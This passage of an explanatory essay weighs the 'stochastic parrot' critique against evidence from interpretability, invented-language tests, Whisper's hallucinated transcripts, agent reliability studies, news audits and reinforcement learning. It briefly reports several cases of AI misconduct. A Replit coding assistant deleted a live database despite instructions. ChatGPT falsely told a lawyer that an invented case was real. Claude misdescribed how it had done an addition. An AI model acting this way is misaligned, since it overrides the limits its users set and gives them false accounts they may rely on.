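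The 2021 paper also stated that training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing just that. He replies on the critics' behalf that the text preserves the form of the sharing but not the intent behind it. However, the dispute is about whether a model can infer that intent from the form.

In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers in the field were split about evenly on whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

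### What researchers find inside the models

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that thought experiments can't settle the matter and that researchers should study whether models' internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. In an early and influential test, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on millions of lists of legal moves from the board game Othello. Each move was just the name of a square, and nothing in the lists described the board or the rules. The trained model's preferred next move was still legal about 99.99% of the time.

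The researchers then trained classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was empty or held a black or white disc. The best probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter when the researchers applied the same method to an untrained model. Because a probe might find information that the model never uses, the researchers also changed the internal numbers so that the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. The model's next moves then mostly fitted the altered board, so it was using this information to choose them.

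Bender and Koller accept that language can be about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts, and an Othello position is another such world. The experiment is therefore direct evidence against the premise that form can't reveal anything beyond itself. The experiment has two limits. First, the researchers knew what the board looked like and labelled the squares for the probes, so finding a structure in the model that matches the board doesn't show that the model understands what the structure stands for. Second, a list of moves is a complete record of a game, whereas web text describes only fragments of the world.

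In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A group of internal features associated with Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also added 36 and 59 correctly by estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit along separate paths. Asked how it had done this, it instead described carrying the one, an explanation that came from text about how people add. Anthropic's tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

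In a different 2025 experiment, John Hewitt and his co-workers added a new word to a model's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent this word and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model could then describe in ordinary English what the word meant, even when English had no close equivalent. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment.

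Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate internal picture, though. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and others trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further to predict the forces between the planets and the sun. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed with the sample of data. The model could extend orbits without having learned the physics that produces them. Models seem to learn the structure behind their data in some cases and a set of shortcuts in others, which is a reason to doubt any argument that settles the question in advance, either way.

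### Rules for invented languages

Zimmerman and colleagues studied this question using only the models' behaviour. They described invented languages in plain English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct results would be very improbable for a model that relied on familiar word patterns. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which lets the model write out its reasoning first. Each produced 50 texts per rule.

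One set of prompts used letter pairs that are rare in English. The researchers asked for an ordinary story, then an ordinary story after a prompt that listed the rare pairs, and then a story in a language built from those pairs. If models merely echo the prompt, the last two stories should contain similar numbers of rare pairs.

| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs in prompt | Story in the invented language |
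|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Qwen without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figures are the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in a text. For the first three models, the researchers had removed comments and other text that was not part of the story. Seeing the pairs increased their use slightly, but the instruction had a much larger effect, except in Llama.

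Another task was to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also required the second verb to be unrelated in meaning, all five models produced verb pairs that were less similar. The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. The endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future in one system, and the future, past and present in the other. This translation had about 15 rules, and all the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. A second translation had about 17 rules and replaced letters with digits and punctuation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. Qwen occasionally got an answer exactly right.

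The models are unlikely to have copied the answers. The researchers searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that their results refute a "strong" parrot hypothesis, which holds that simple patterns of co-occurring words explain everything that models do. They don't claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding, and they examined only the models' output. The paper, the first of two parts, contains a copying error that left two of the three versions of one story prompt identical, but this probably doesn't explain differences as large as those in the table.

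The study is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than its title suggests. Their argument applies to models trained only to predict text, and Llama was the only such model in the study. It did worst, and its use of rare pairs in the invented language was not reliably different from echoing. The tasks also mostly concern letters, endings and word order, which are matters of form. A model can follow the rule about "-qw" without connecting any word to what it refers to. The results are still evidence against the view that chatbots can only recombine familiar phrases.

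### Images, tools and feedback

Most current chatbots are not pure language models as the term was used in 2020. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't apply to a system whose training includes more than form, such as photographs paired with text or records of conversations that show whether a speaker achieved the intended result. Such a system could learn meaning to the extent that the extra data reflect people's intents.

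Models that learn from images with captions can now count the jumping dogs in a photograph, one of the tests Bender and Koller had called impossible for a text-only model. Bender grants that such models may meet the 2020 definition, but only in "an extremely thin way". The concession is narrow, since a caption links words to pictures without the shared attention through which children learn. Still, it makes the connection between words and things a matter of degree, which raises the question of how much more data, and of what sort, would strengthen that connection in an image model.

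Some defenders compare text-only models to Deafblind people, who develop rich concepts without sight or hearing. Bender objects that the comparison dehumanises Deafblind people, because nobody has shown that language models have inner lives or relationships. The comparison also fails because Deafblind people learn through touch and from other people, so their example doesn't show that a mind could do without every sense.

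Post-training adds a different kind of information. When raters reward a reply for giving the user what they wanted, they provide evidence of what the user meant. Ratings are a crude measure of success, but they resemble the records of successful conversation that Bender and Koller had in mind.

Tools connect a model to events as they happen. Software can treat a model's output as a command, carry it out and add the result to the next prompt. Salvaggio doubts that this changes much, because a chatbot with live data can confirm that a train has left, but still receives the data as text. The data do arrive as text, but they change when the train moves, unlike the sentences in an old corpus. A passenger who reads the departure board also learns about the train through text, although the passenger has other ways to find out what a train is. Tools can therefore tie a model's statements to particular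 facts, but they do not supply the experience that people bring to the words.

### The linguists' dispute

Linguists disagree about whether they can learn anything about language from language models. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald think they can, and in December 2025 Lupyan defended their view against two groups of critics in *Large language models have learned to use language*. One group, which includes Johan Bolhuis and Elliot Murphy, works in the tradition of Noam Chomsky and argues that models lack the principles of grammatical structure that underlie human language. The other includes Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote in a 2025 book that models manipulate form with "neither understanding nor communicative intent".

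Murphy and his co-authors asked ChatGPT to draw a tree diagram of a complicated sentence and took its failure as evidence that it lacks the principles of grammar. Lupyan replies that a five-year-old uses language very well and can't draw such a diagram either. Lupyan argues that competence shows in use, and cites a 2025 study in which models passed the Turing test. In Lupyan's own informal experiment, GPT-5 and human participants tried to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Readers rated the two sets as about equally meaningless and could not reliably tell GPT-5's sentences from the human ones. Models without post-training struggled with this task, but even a small amount of training on instructions seemed to give them the ability.

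The reply to Murphy is convincing, because the test confused using grammar with describing it. It doesn't answer Bender's point, since she doesn't ask models to draw syntax trees. Lupyan's main argument against her is that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't all be too foolish to tell competent language from parroting. But Bender and Koller think everyone interprets fluent language automatically, and a large number of users is no evidence against that. Both sides also appeal to the use of language, which for Lupyan means inferring what people think, sharing goals and persuading. Bender and Koller hold that people give words meaning by using them with each other, but they deny that a record of which words occur together is the same as that use.

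Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further and adopts the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything that people say and write. Mańczak held that the frequency of expressions is the main force that shapes a language, and that a linguist's analysis counts for little until someone can use it to produce sentences. Language models pass this test and, in Borchmann's view, Chomsky's grammars never did. This is a fair challenge to theories that have not led to a working grammar. But it answers Bender only by definition, which is the fault people find in her argument too, though she reaches the opposite conclusion. If language is just text, then a good model of text is a good model of language, and the question of meaning does not arise.

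Mańczak took a more limited position, that people define most words through other words but have to take a few basic ones as given, like the axioms of mathematics. A text-only model has no obvious source for the meanings of those basic words. Borchmann answers that nobody requires a calculator to understand "1+2" before relying on it. That is a good reason to use a model that works, but it does not address Bender's claim about understanding.

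### What readers supply

The octopus story contains a second argument, about A. The reply "Cool idea, great job!" makes sense to A because people who write English normally mean something by it, and A assumes that this writer does too. Bender and Koller conclude that A makes sense of the octopus's messages, which don't make sense by themselves. They cite ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that people became attached to even though they knew it was a program. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), Mitchell describes the resulting mistake, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that language models are intelligent because they are fluent.

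Bender connects this habit with ordinary reading, in which people imagine a mind behind a text even when its writer is far away or dead and can't be asked what a sentence meant. Research suggests that such impressions have practical effects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites studies in which human-like features in a chatbot's interface changed people's judgments of its accuracy and of the risks of using it.

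This claim is about people and doesn't depend on whether Bender and Koller are right about models. People read meaning into ELIZA's messages although the program understood nothing. They would do the same with a machine that understood every word, as they do with human writers. Even if models do learn meaning, people could still trust them too readily because they write well. Teaching readers to stop imagining a mind behind the text would not show whether the model understood it.

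A conversation that seems intelligent is weak evidence about the program, because readers supply some of the meaning themselves. That habit can't explain results that don't depend on how generously someone reads them, such as GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic or how closely Qwen's translations matched an answer key.

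## How reliably the models work in use

The critics' fifth claim is that chatbots are not right often enough to be relied on at work, whether or not they understand anything. Gebru's reason is that engineers normally decide what a device is for before they build it. Nobody designs one vehicle to carry a single passenger, a hundred passengers or a helicopter over land and sea. In her February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, she gave speech recognition as an example of a well-defined task, because the input is a recording and the output should be the words spoken in it. She argues that nobody can state how ChatGPT's output should relate to its input, so nobody can make it safe.

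She cites Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that gathers recordings and builds tools only for the Māori language, as one model for narrower tools. She proposes that such organisations share data and offer their tools through a common interface, so a customer who needs both Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages can get them in one place.

Her argument points to a real difficulty in testing chatbots, which is that many requests have no single correct answer and developers can't predict what people will ask. The number of possible inputs isn't the difficulty. A speech recogniser also has unlimited inputs, since no two recordings are the same, but testers can still measure its errors because every recording has a correct transcript and they can collect recordings like the ones users will make.

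A buyer can often define a specific task for a general model and test the model on it. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes can decide what a good summary contains, collect typical notes and count the errors. The result applies only to that use and is little evidence of how well the same model gives legal advice. People can test a general model one use at a time, but its developer can't test every use before release. This doesn't support a conclusion as strong as "never going to be safe", but her advice to define the task first is still sound.

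### Invented speech in Whisper's transcripts

Gebru cites Whisper, OpenAI's program for transcribing and translating speech, as an example of the damage. She said it can produce whole passages that nobody spoke, whereas older speech recognisers misheard words but did not do this. In the case she described, Whisper transcribed a remark about a necklace as a story about a man who killed people with a "terror knife".

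The example is real, although she seems to have misremembered the original words. In the version published in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added several sentences the speaker hadn't said, including the one about the knife.

The researchers used 13,140 short recordings of interviews, about 40% with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the recordings through Whisper twice in spring 2023. They then looked for passages that differed between the two runs and made the transcript longer than the speech, and checked these by hand. Whisper had invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

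"Careless Whisper" found that OpenAI's speech-to-text program, Whisper, invented text in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for other speakers. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference, since recordings of speakers with aphasia contained no speech for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the others. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false claim of authority. The false claims of authority included "Thank you for watching!", familiar from YouTube. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the program, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had led to invented text still did so.

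Hospitals were using Whisper by then. For *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024), Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers who described the problem. Schellmann had also worked on the 2024 study, so the article and the study are not independent. Slashdot's *Researchers Say AI Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024) quotes a passage saying that a medical product from the company Nabla erased the original audio, which supports Gebru's complaint that nobody can check such a transcript afterwards.

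It is less clear that the fault comes from building one model for many tasks. Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison can't show how often the other services invent text on other recordings.

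Later tests found the same fault in other speech recognisers, which have a much narrower job than chatbots. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech and not OpenAI's Whisper, used recordings that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of them, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%.

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, gives a more convincing explanation. The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the sound. When the sound gives it little guidance, it keeps producing probable text, as it was trained to. Whisper's well-defined task allowed researchers to prove that it was making things up, but did not by itself prevent the fault.

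### A general speech recogniser against narrower ones

Zolkepli also compared Whisper with two versions that the developer Mesolitica had trained further for Malay. Lower figures are better in every row.

| Errors | Whisper large-v3 | Malay version of large-v2 | Malay version of turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent clips with invented words | 61.9% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
| Clips of other non-speech sound with invented words | 89.9% | 76.0% | 9.3% |
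| Word errors, English | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| Word errors, Malaysian speech | 31.8% | 42.3% | 60.7% |
| Character errors, typical language of 58 | 7.5% | 105% | 126% |

The error rates can exceed 100% because a program can add more wrong characters than the speech contained. The Malay version of turbo invented the least text, but it tended to write nothing when people were speaking. It recovered only 41.1% of short phrases in the audio, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3.

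Both narrower versions did worse than the general model, Whisper large-v3, even on Malaysian speech, where people often mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in a sentence. One of the Malay versions matched Whisper in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the decline in performance.

Other specialised systems do better than Whisper within their range. Canary-1B-v2 covers 25 languages, nearly all of them European, and its developers report an average word error rate of 8.1% on them, compared with 9.9% for Whisper. Customers who need one of those languages have a good reason to choose Canary, but Whisper covers 99 languages, so Canary isn't an option for many other people. The system in *Whisper-Aware LLM* learned to estimate how uncertain a signal is, and wrote text for only 4.5% of the noise recordings, although its own developers assembled that test.

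Zolkepli then made Whisper more reliable without narrowing its purpose. The new training data included recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts, and recordings in which people really said the phrases Whisper tends to produce by mistake. The best version produced text for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still produced text for 47.8% of another collection of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%. Gebru's principle helped here in a form she did not propose, because the model stayed general but was trained to handle recordings with nothing to transcribe.

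### Narrow tools that did not work

A product built for a single purpose can still fail. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collects 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorts them by cause, and many of its examples are single-purpose tools.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The data can't reveal what the program is supposed to predict | Software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces |
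| Engineering failure | Developers choose poor data or a poor design, or leave out a safeguard | An Idaho formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two thirds of their records |
| Failure after release | Conditions or users differ from what developers expected | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication failure | Sellers exaggerate what the product can do | ScaleFactor, which advertised automatic bookkeeping while accountants did most of the work |

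In one British case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take their English exam. The company classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts later disagreed about the software's error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. The task was very well defined, but nobody had measured the errors before officials acted on the results.

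Raji and colleagues chose cases in which something had failed, so their collection can't show what share of products fail. But it does weaken the idea that narrow tools are safe because they are narrow. They mainly object that people who debate whether a system is fair, or whether criminals might misuse it, often assume that it works. They also note that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. This legal remedy partly addresses Gebru's problem of the missing task, because a company that advertises a chatbot for medical notes has named a task on which others can test the chatbot.

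### Two ways to score 90%

Most tests report average accuracy, the share of tasks a system completes correctly. Reliability concerns how failures are distributed, whether users can foresee them and how much harm the failures do.

Suppose two assistants each complete 90% of a set of tasks. The erratic one has a 90% chance of success each time it attempts any task, while the steady one always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. The table gives the chance, averaged across tasks, that every attempt at a task succeeds.

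| Attempts at the same task | Erratic assistant | Steady assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% |

Users of a steady assistant, which fails at the same tasks every time, can learn which tasks to do themselves. An erratic assistant, which fails at random, is better when failures are easy to spot, because retrying each failure once raises its success rate from 90% to 99%, while the steady assistant would fail again.

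In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure such differences with methods adapted from aviation and nuclear engineering. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency of results, they run each task several times, compute the share *p* of successful runs, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The erratic assistant would score 0.8², or 0.64, and the steady one would score 1, because failing every time also counts as consistent.

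Robustness is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy. If rewording the instructions lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.9. For predictability, the researchers ask the system how confident it is and square the difference between this confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). They then subtract the average of these squares from 1. A system that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.91. It would score 1 if it reported full confidence before every success and none before every failure.

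Safety depends on how often a system breaks a rule and how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a single disaster among 99 runs in which the system behaved well.

### How errors compound, and how checks help

Reliability matters most in long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*. With 99% success per step, an agent would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

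Checking each step lowers the error rate. Suppose the check catches a share *c* of errors and never rejects correct work, and the agent retries whenever the check finds an error. If each attempt is wrong with probability *e*, the chance that a wrong step gets through falls to *e*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *ec*). With *e* at 1% and *c* at 90%, that chance is about 0.1%.

| Steps | Success without checks | Success with a check that catches 90% of errors |
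|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36% |

With the check, tasks in this example can be about ten times as long for the same chance of success. A perfect check would stop errors from compounding, which is why computer-checked proofs can run to millions of lines.

The calculation assumes that a new attempt can succeed where the last one failed. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, the check can only signal it to stop. The formula without checks is also too pessimistic for many real tasks, since agents sometimes notice an error later and repair it. Some errors can't be undone, so a check must come before the agent acts. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

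### Whether newer agents are more reliable

An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by browsing the web or changing a booking. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

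Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and almost not at all in the research tasks. Newer models reported their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was worded differently.

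Smaller and older models also lose accuracy when questions are reworded. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had another model reword about 600 school science questions, and the accuracy of two models with 7 billion parameters each fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some of the rewordings changed the meaning of the question, which accounts for part of the loss.

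The way Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency accounts for some of the slow progress. A model that always fails at a hard task scores 1 on it, while a more useful successor that succeeds half of the time scores 0. This may be one reason why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. It can't explain why, in the research tasks, newer models were no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some were worse. Users need that difference in confidence to know which answers to check.

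Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models are far from never failing on realistic tasks, and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model that never failed would also be perfectly consistent. Expecting more capable models to become reliable is more plausible for a fixed task that models have nearly mastered, where further gains in accuracy must also make the results more consistent.

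Faulty tests can also make models look less reliable than they are. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. When the team left those tasks out, almost every agent scored higher for predictability and safety. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and none of the models released in autumn 2026. It is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can differ, but weaker evidence of how much they differ today.

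### Faults that don't come from web text

Some of the inconsistency does not come from web text. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which removes the random choice of tokens, but the results still varied from run to run, and they point to the computing itself as the cause. A computer rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the run may then differ too.

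The models' sensitivity to rewording further supports Gebru's argument. A customer's phrasing can't affect a booking form with fixed fields, but a model that accepts any text can respond to every part of it, including parts that should make no difference. The researchers could still measure this weakness in general models because they gave the models defined tasks.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest studies of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries in Europe and North America put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

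| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% includes answers with problems other than inaccuracy. Problems with sources, such as a link that did not support the claim, affected 31% of answers, and significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini also raises the average considerably, as the other three had problems in about 34% of their answers. In one case, Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by quoting a satirical radio programme as if it were news.

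The design probably made the results somewhat worse than ordinary use would. The questions included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people wouldn't add and which gave the assistants another way to fail. The raters also worked for organisations that have a stake in how chatbots use their journalism. Still, the pattern across questions is plausible. 9% of answers about the number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, a figure that kept changing.

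The assistants were improving. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025. Their refusal rate also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, so they had not improved by becoming more cautious.

These products have changed since, but they still make errors with the news. The British fact-checker Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about faked content and false claims online, even after it had published corrections. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgment. Such failures can make a conspiracy theory seem more respectable.

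More people now use AI assistants for news. The EBU report cited a 2025 survey in which 7% of people did so, and the figure reached 10% in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Readers could catch many errors by following the links in AI answers, but *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only a quarter of ChatGPT users say they click on them.

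### Court filings and programming

Lawyers have also failed to check chatbots' output. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. One of them had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it said that it was. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such incidents, which had several hundred entries from around the world by the end of 2025. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which lawyers corrected a chatbot's mistakes. It shows that professionals often skip this check even when they have a duty to do it and databases that make it easy.

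Checking also takes time, which can cancel the benefit of a fast answer. In 2025 the evaluation group METR published a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. When allowed to use AI, they worked mainly with the editor Cursor and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, and accepted less than half of the code it suggested. Yet they believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. Current models are far better at programming, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but users' satisfaction is still poor evidence that a tool works.

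How reliable a model needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that issues airline refunds by itself has no such reviewer, so a 90% success rate that might be useful in a coding assistant may be unacceptable to the airline.

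### Compared with people and older tools

Defenders reply that because people and older programs also make mistakes, an error rate means little unless it is compared with that of the alternative. This is a fair demand, and much of the evidence doesn't meet it. The broadcasters did not have journalists rate human-written answers to the same questions, and the study of Whisper did not compare its transcripts with notes a doctor would write from memory.

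*AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a recent test that compared chatbots with search engines. The American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard based the questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so the result depends on the product as well as on the use of a language model.

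Older speech recognition services also make more errors for some speakers than for others. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared Whisper with the five rival services from the 2024 study, using transcripts from October 2023. Every service's error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. Rev AI, the most accurate, had an error rate of 12% for them and 6% for other speakers. A clinic that replaced Whisper with one of these services might have avoided some invented text, but its transcripts would still have been less accurate for patients with aphasia than for others.

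The kind of error matters as well as the number. The usual measure for transcripts, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. A 100-word statement has a 5% error rate whether five words are misheard or a five-word confession is invented at the end. Koenecke and colleagues note that a reader can easily work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins". But a reader would need the recording to find out that the speaker had never confessed.

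## What the growth in capability answers, and what it does not

Defenders of language models mostly answer the critics with results, which improved greatly between 2025 and 2026. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, and contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. It also solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved, as henry reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

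In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same model got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, for less than $3 each on average. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. With only 50 problems, the true success rate on calculations of this kind could be as low as about 89%, which would still be remarkable.

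On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

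### One step of reinforcement learning

Companies don't fully disclose how they train their best models, but their announcements and open models show the main methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Developers still train ever larger models on ever more text, then continue training them on smaller, carefully selected collections. Olmo 3's developers, for example, pretrained it on 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 100 billion tokens with a much larger share of mathematics, code and worked reasoning.

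The largest change since 2021 is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check. Suppose a model can try to solve a problem by induction or by direct calculation, and only induction works. At first it chooses induction 25% of the time. The software has the model attempt the problem eight times, and a checker awards 1 point for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The software then subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward.

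| Method | Attempts | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 2 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Direct calculation | 6 | 0 | −0.25 |

An algorithm now adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive number more probable and those in attempts with a negative number less probable. In a toy model with only these two methods, the probability *p* of induction is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the model's score for induction minus its score for the other method. At 25%, *d* is −1.10. Averaged over the eight attempts, the update raises *d* by 2*p*(1 − *p*) times the step size. With a step size of 1, that is 0.375, so *d* becomes −0.72 and the probability of induction rises to 33%. If the share of attempts that use induction keeps matching its probability, two more steps raise it to 43% and then 55%. Real updates are much smaller and change billions of parameters at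 once.

If all eight attempts fail, every number in the last column is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will get at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will get one in about one group in 125,000. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and this ability comes largely from pretraining.

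The same procedure can teach a model to reason at length before answering. If attempts in which the model tests an intermediate result succeed more often, the update makes such testing more probable, although nobody has written an example of it. The model can also use tools to get new information during an attempt. It can run a program or submit part of a proof to Lean, read the error message and try again. The quality of the checker matters a great deal because checking only the final answer also rewards a bad argument that happens to reach the right number. Lean avoids this weakness by checking every step.

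### How far this is from the model of 2021

In pretraining, a method that appears in a quarter of comparable texts should get a probability of about 25%, whether or not it works. Under reinforcement learning, its probability depends on how often it succeeds. A mistake that is common on the web can therefore become rare in the model's output, if a checker can recognise it. This differs from the system that Bender and colleagues described, whose training never measured whether a statement was correct.

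Some of the dispute comes from using one name for both language models and the systems built around them. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro lists five things that people call "LLMs": a model after pretraining alone, a model tuned for chat, an agent with tools, a combination of people and models, and a finished product. Gilestro defends the models' intelligence, but makes the strongest claims about the last three and very few about the pretrained model. Mitchell limits "stochastic parrot" to language models without the systems around them, so someone could accept both positions without contradiction.

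The new methods also support part of the critics' point about data. Bender and colleagues urged developers to invest in carefully selected text rather than take in everything on the web. Developers now spend heavily on selected text, expert examples and problems with checkable answers, which they would have had no reason to do if raw web text had been enough. But they did not accept the critics' limit on size. They added the selected material to an enormous crawl, and most still don't say what either contains.

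The critics proposed that developers collect no more text than people could thoroughly document. It later became clear that this limit might have produced a model too weak to solve any of the problems used in reinforcement learning, so there would have been few correct answers to reinforce. Nobody has tested this at scale, and a small, well-documented corpus might still do better than expected.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

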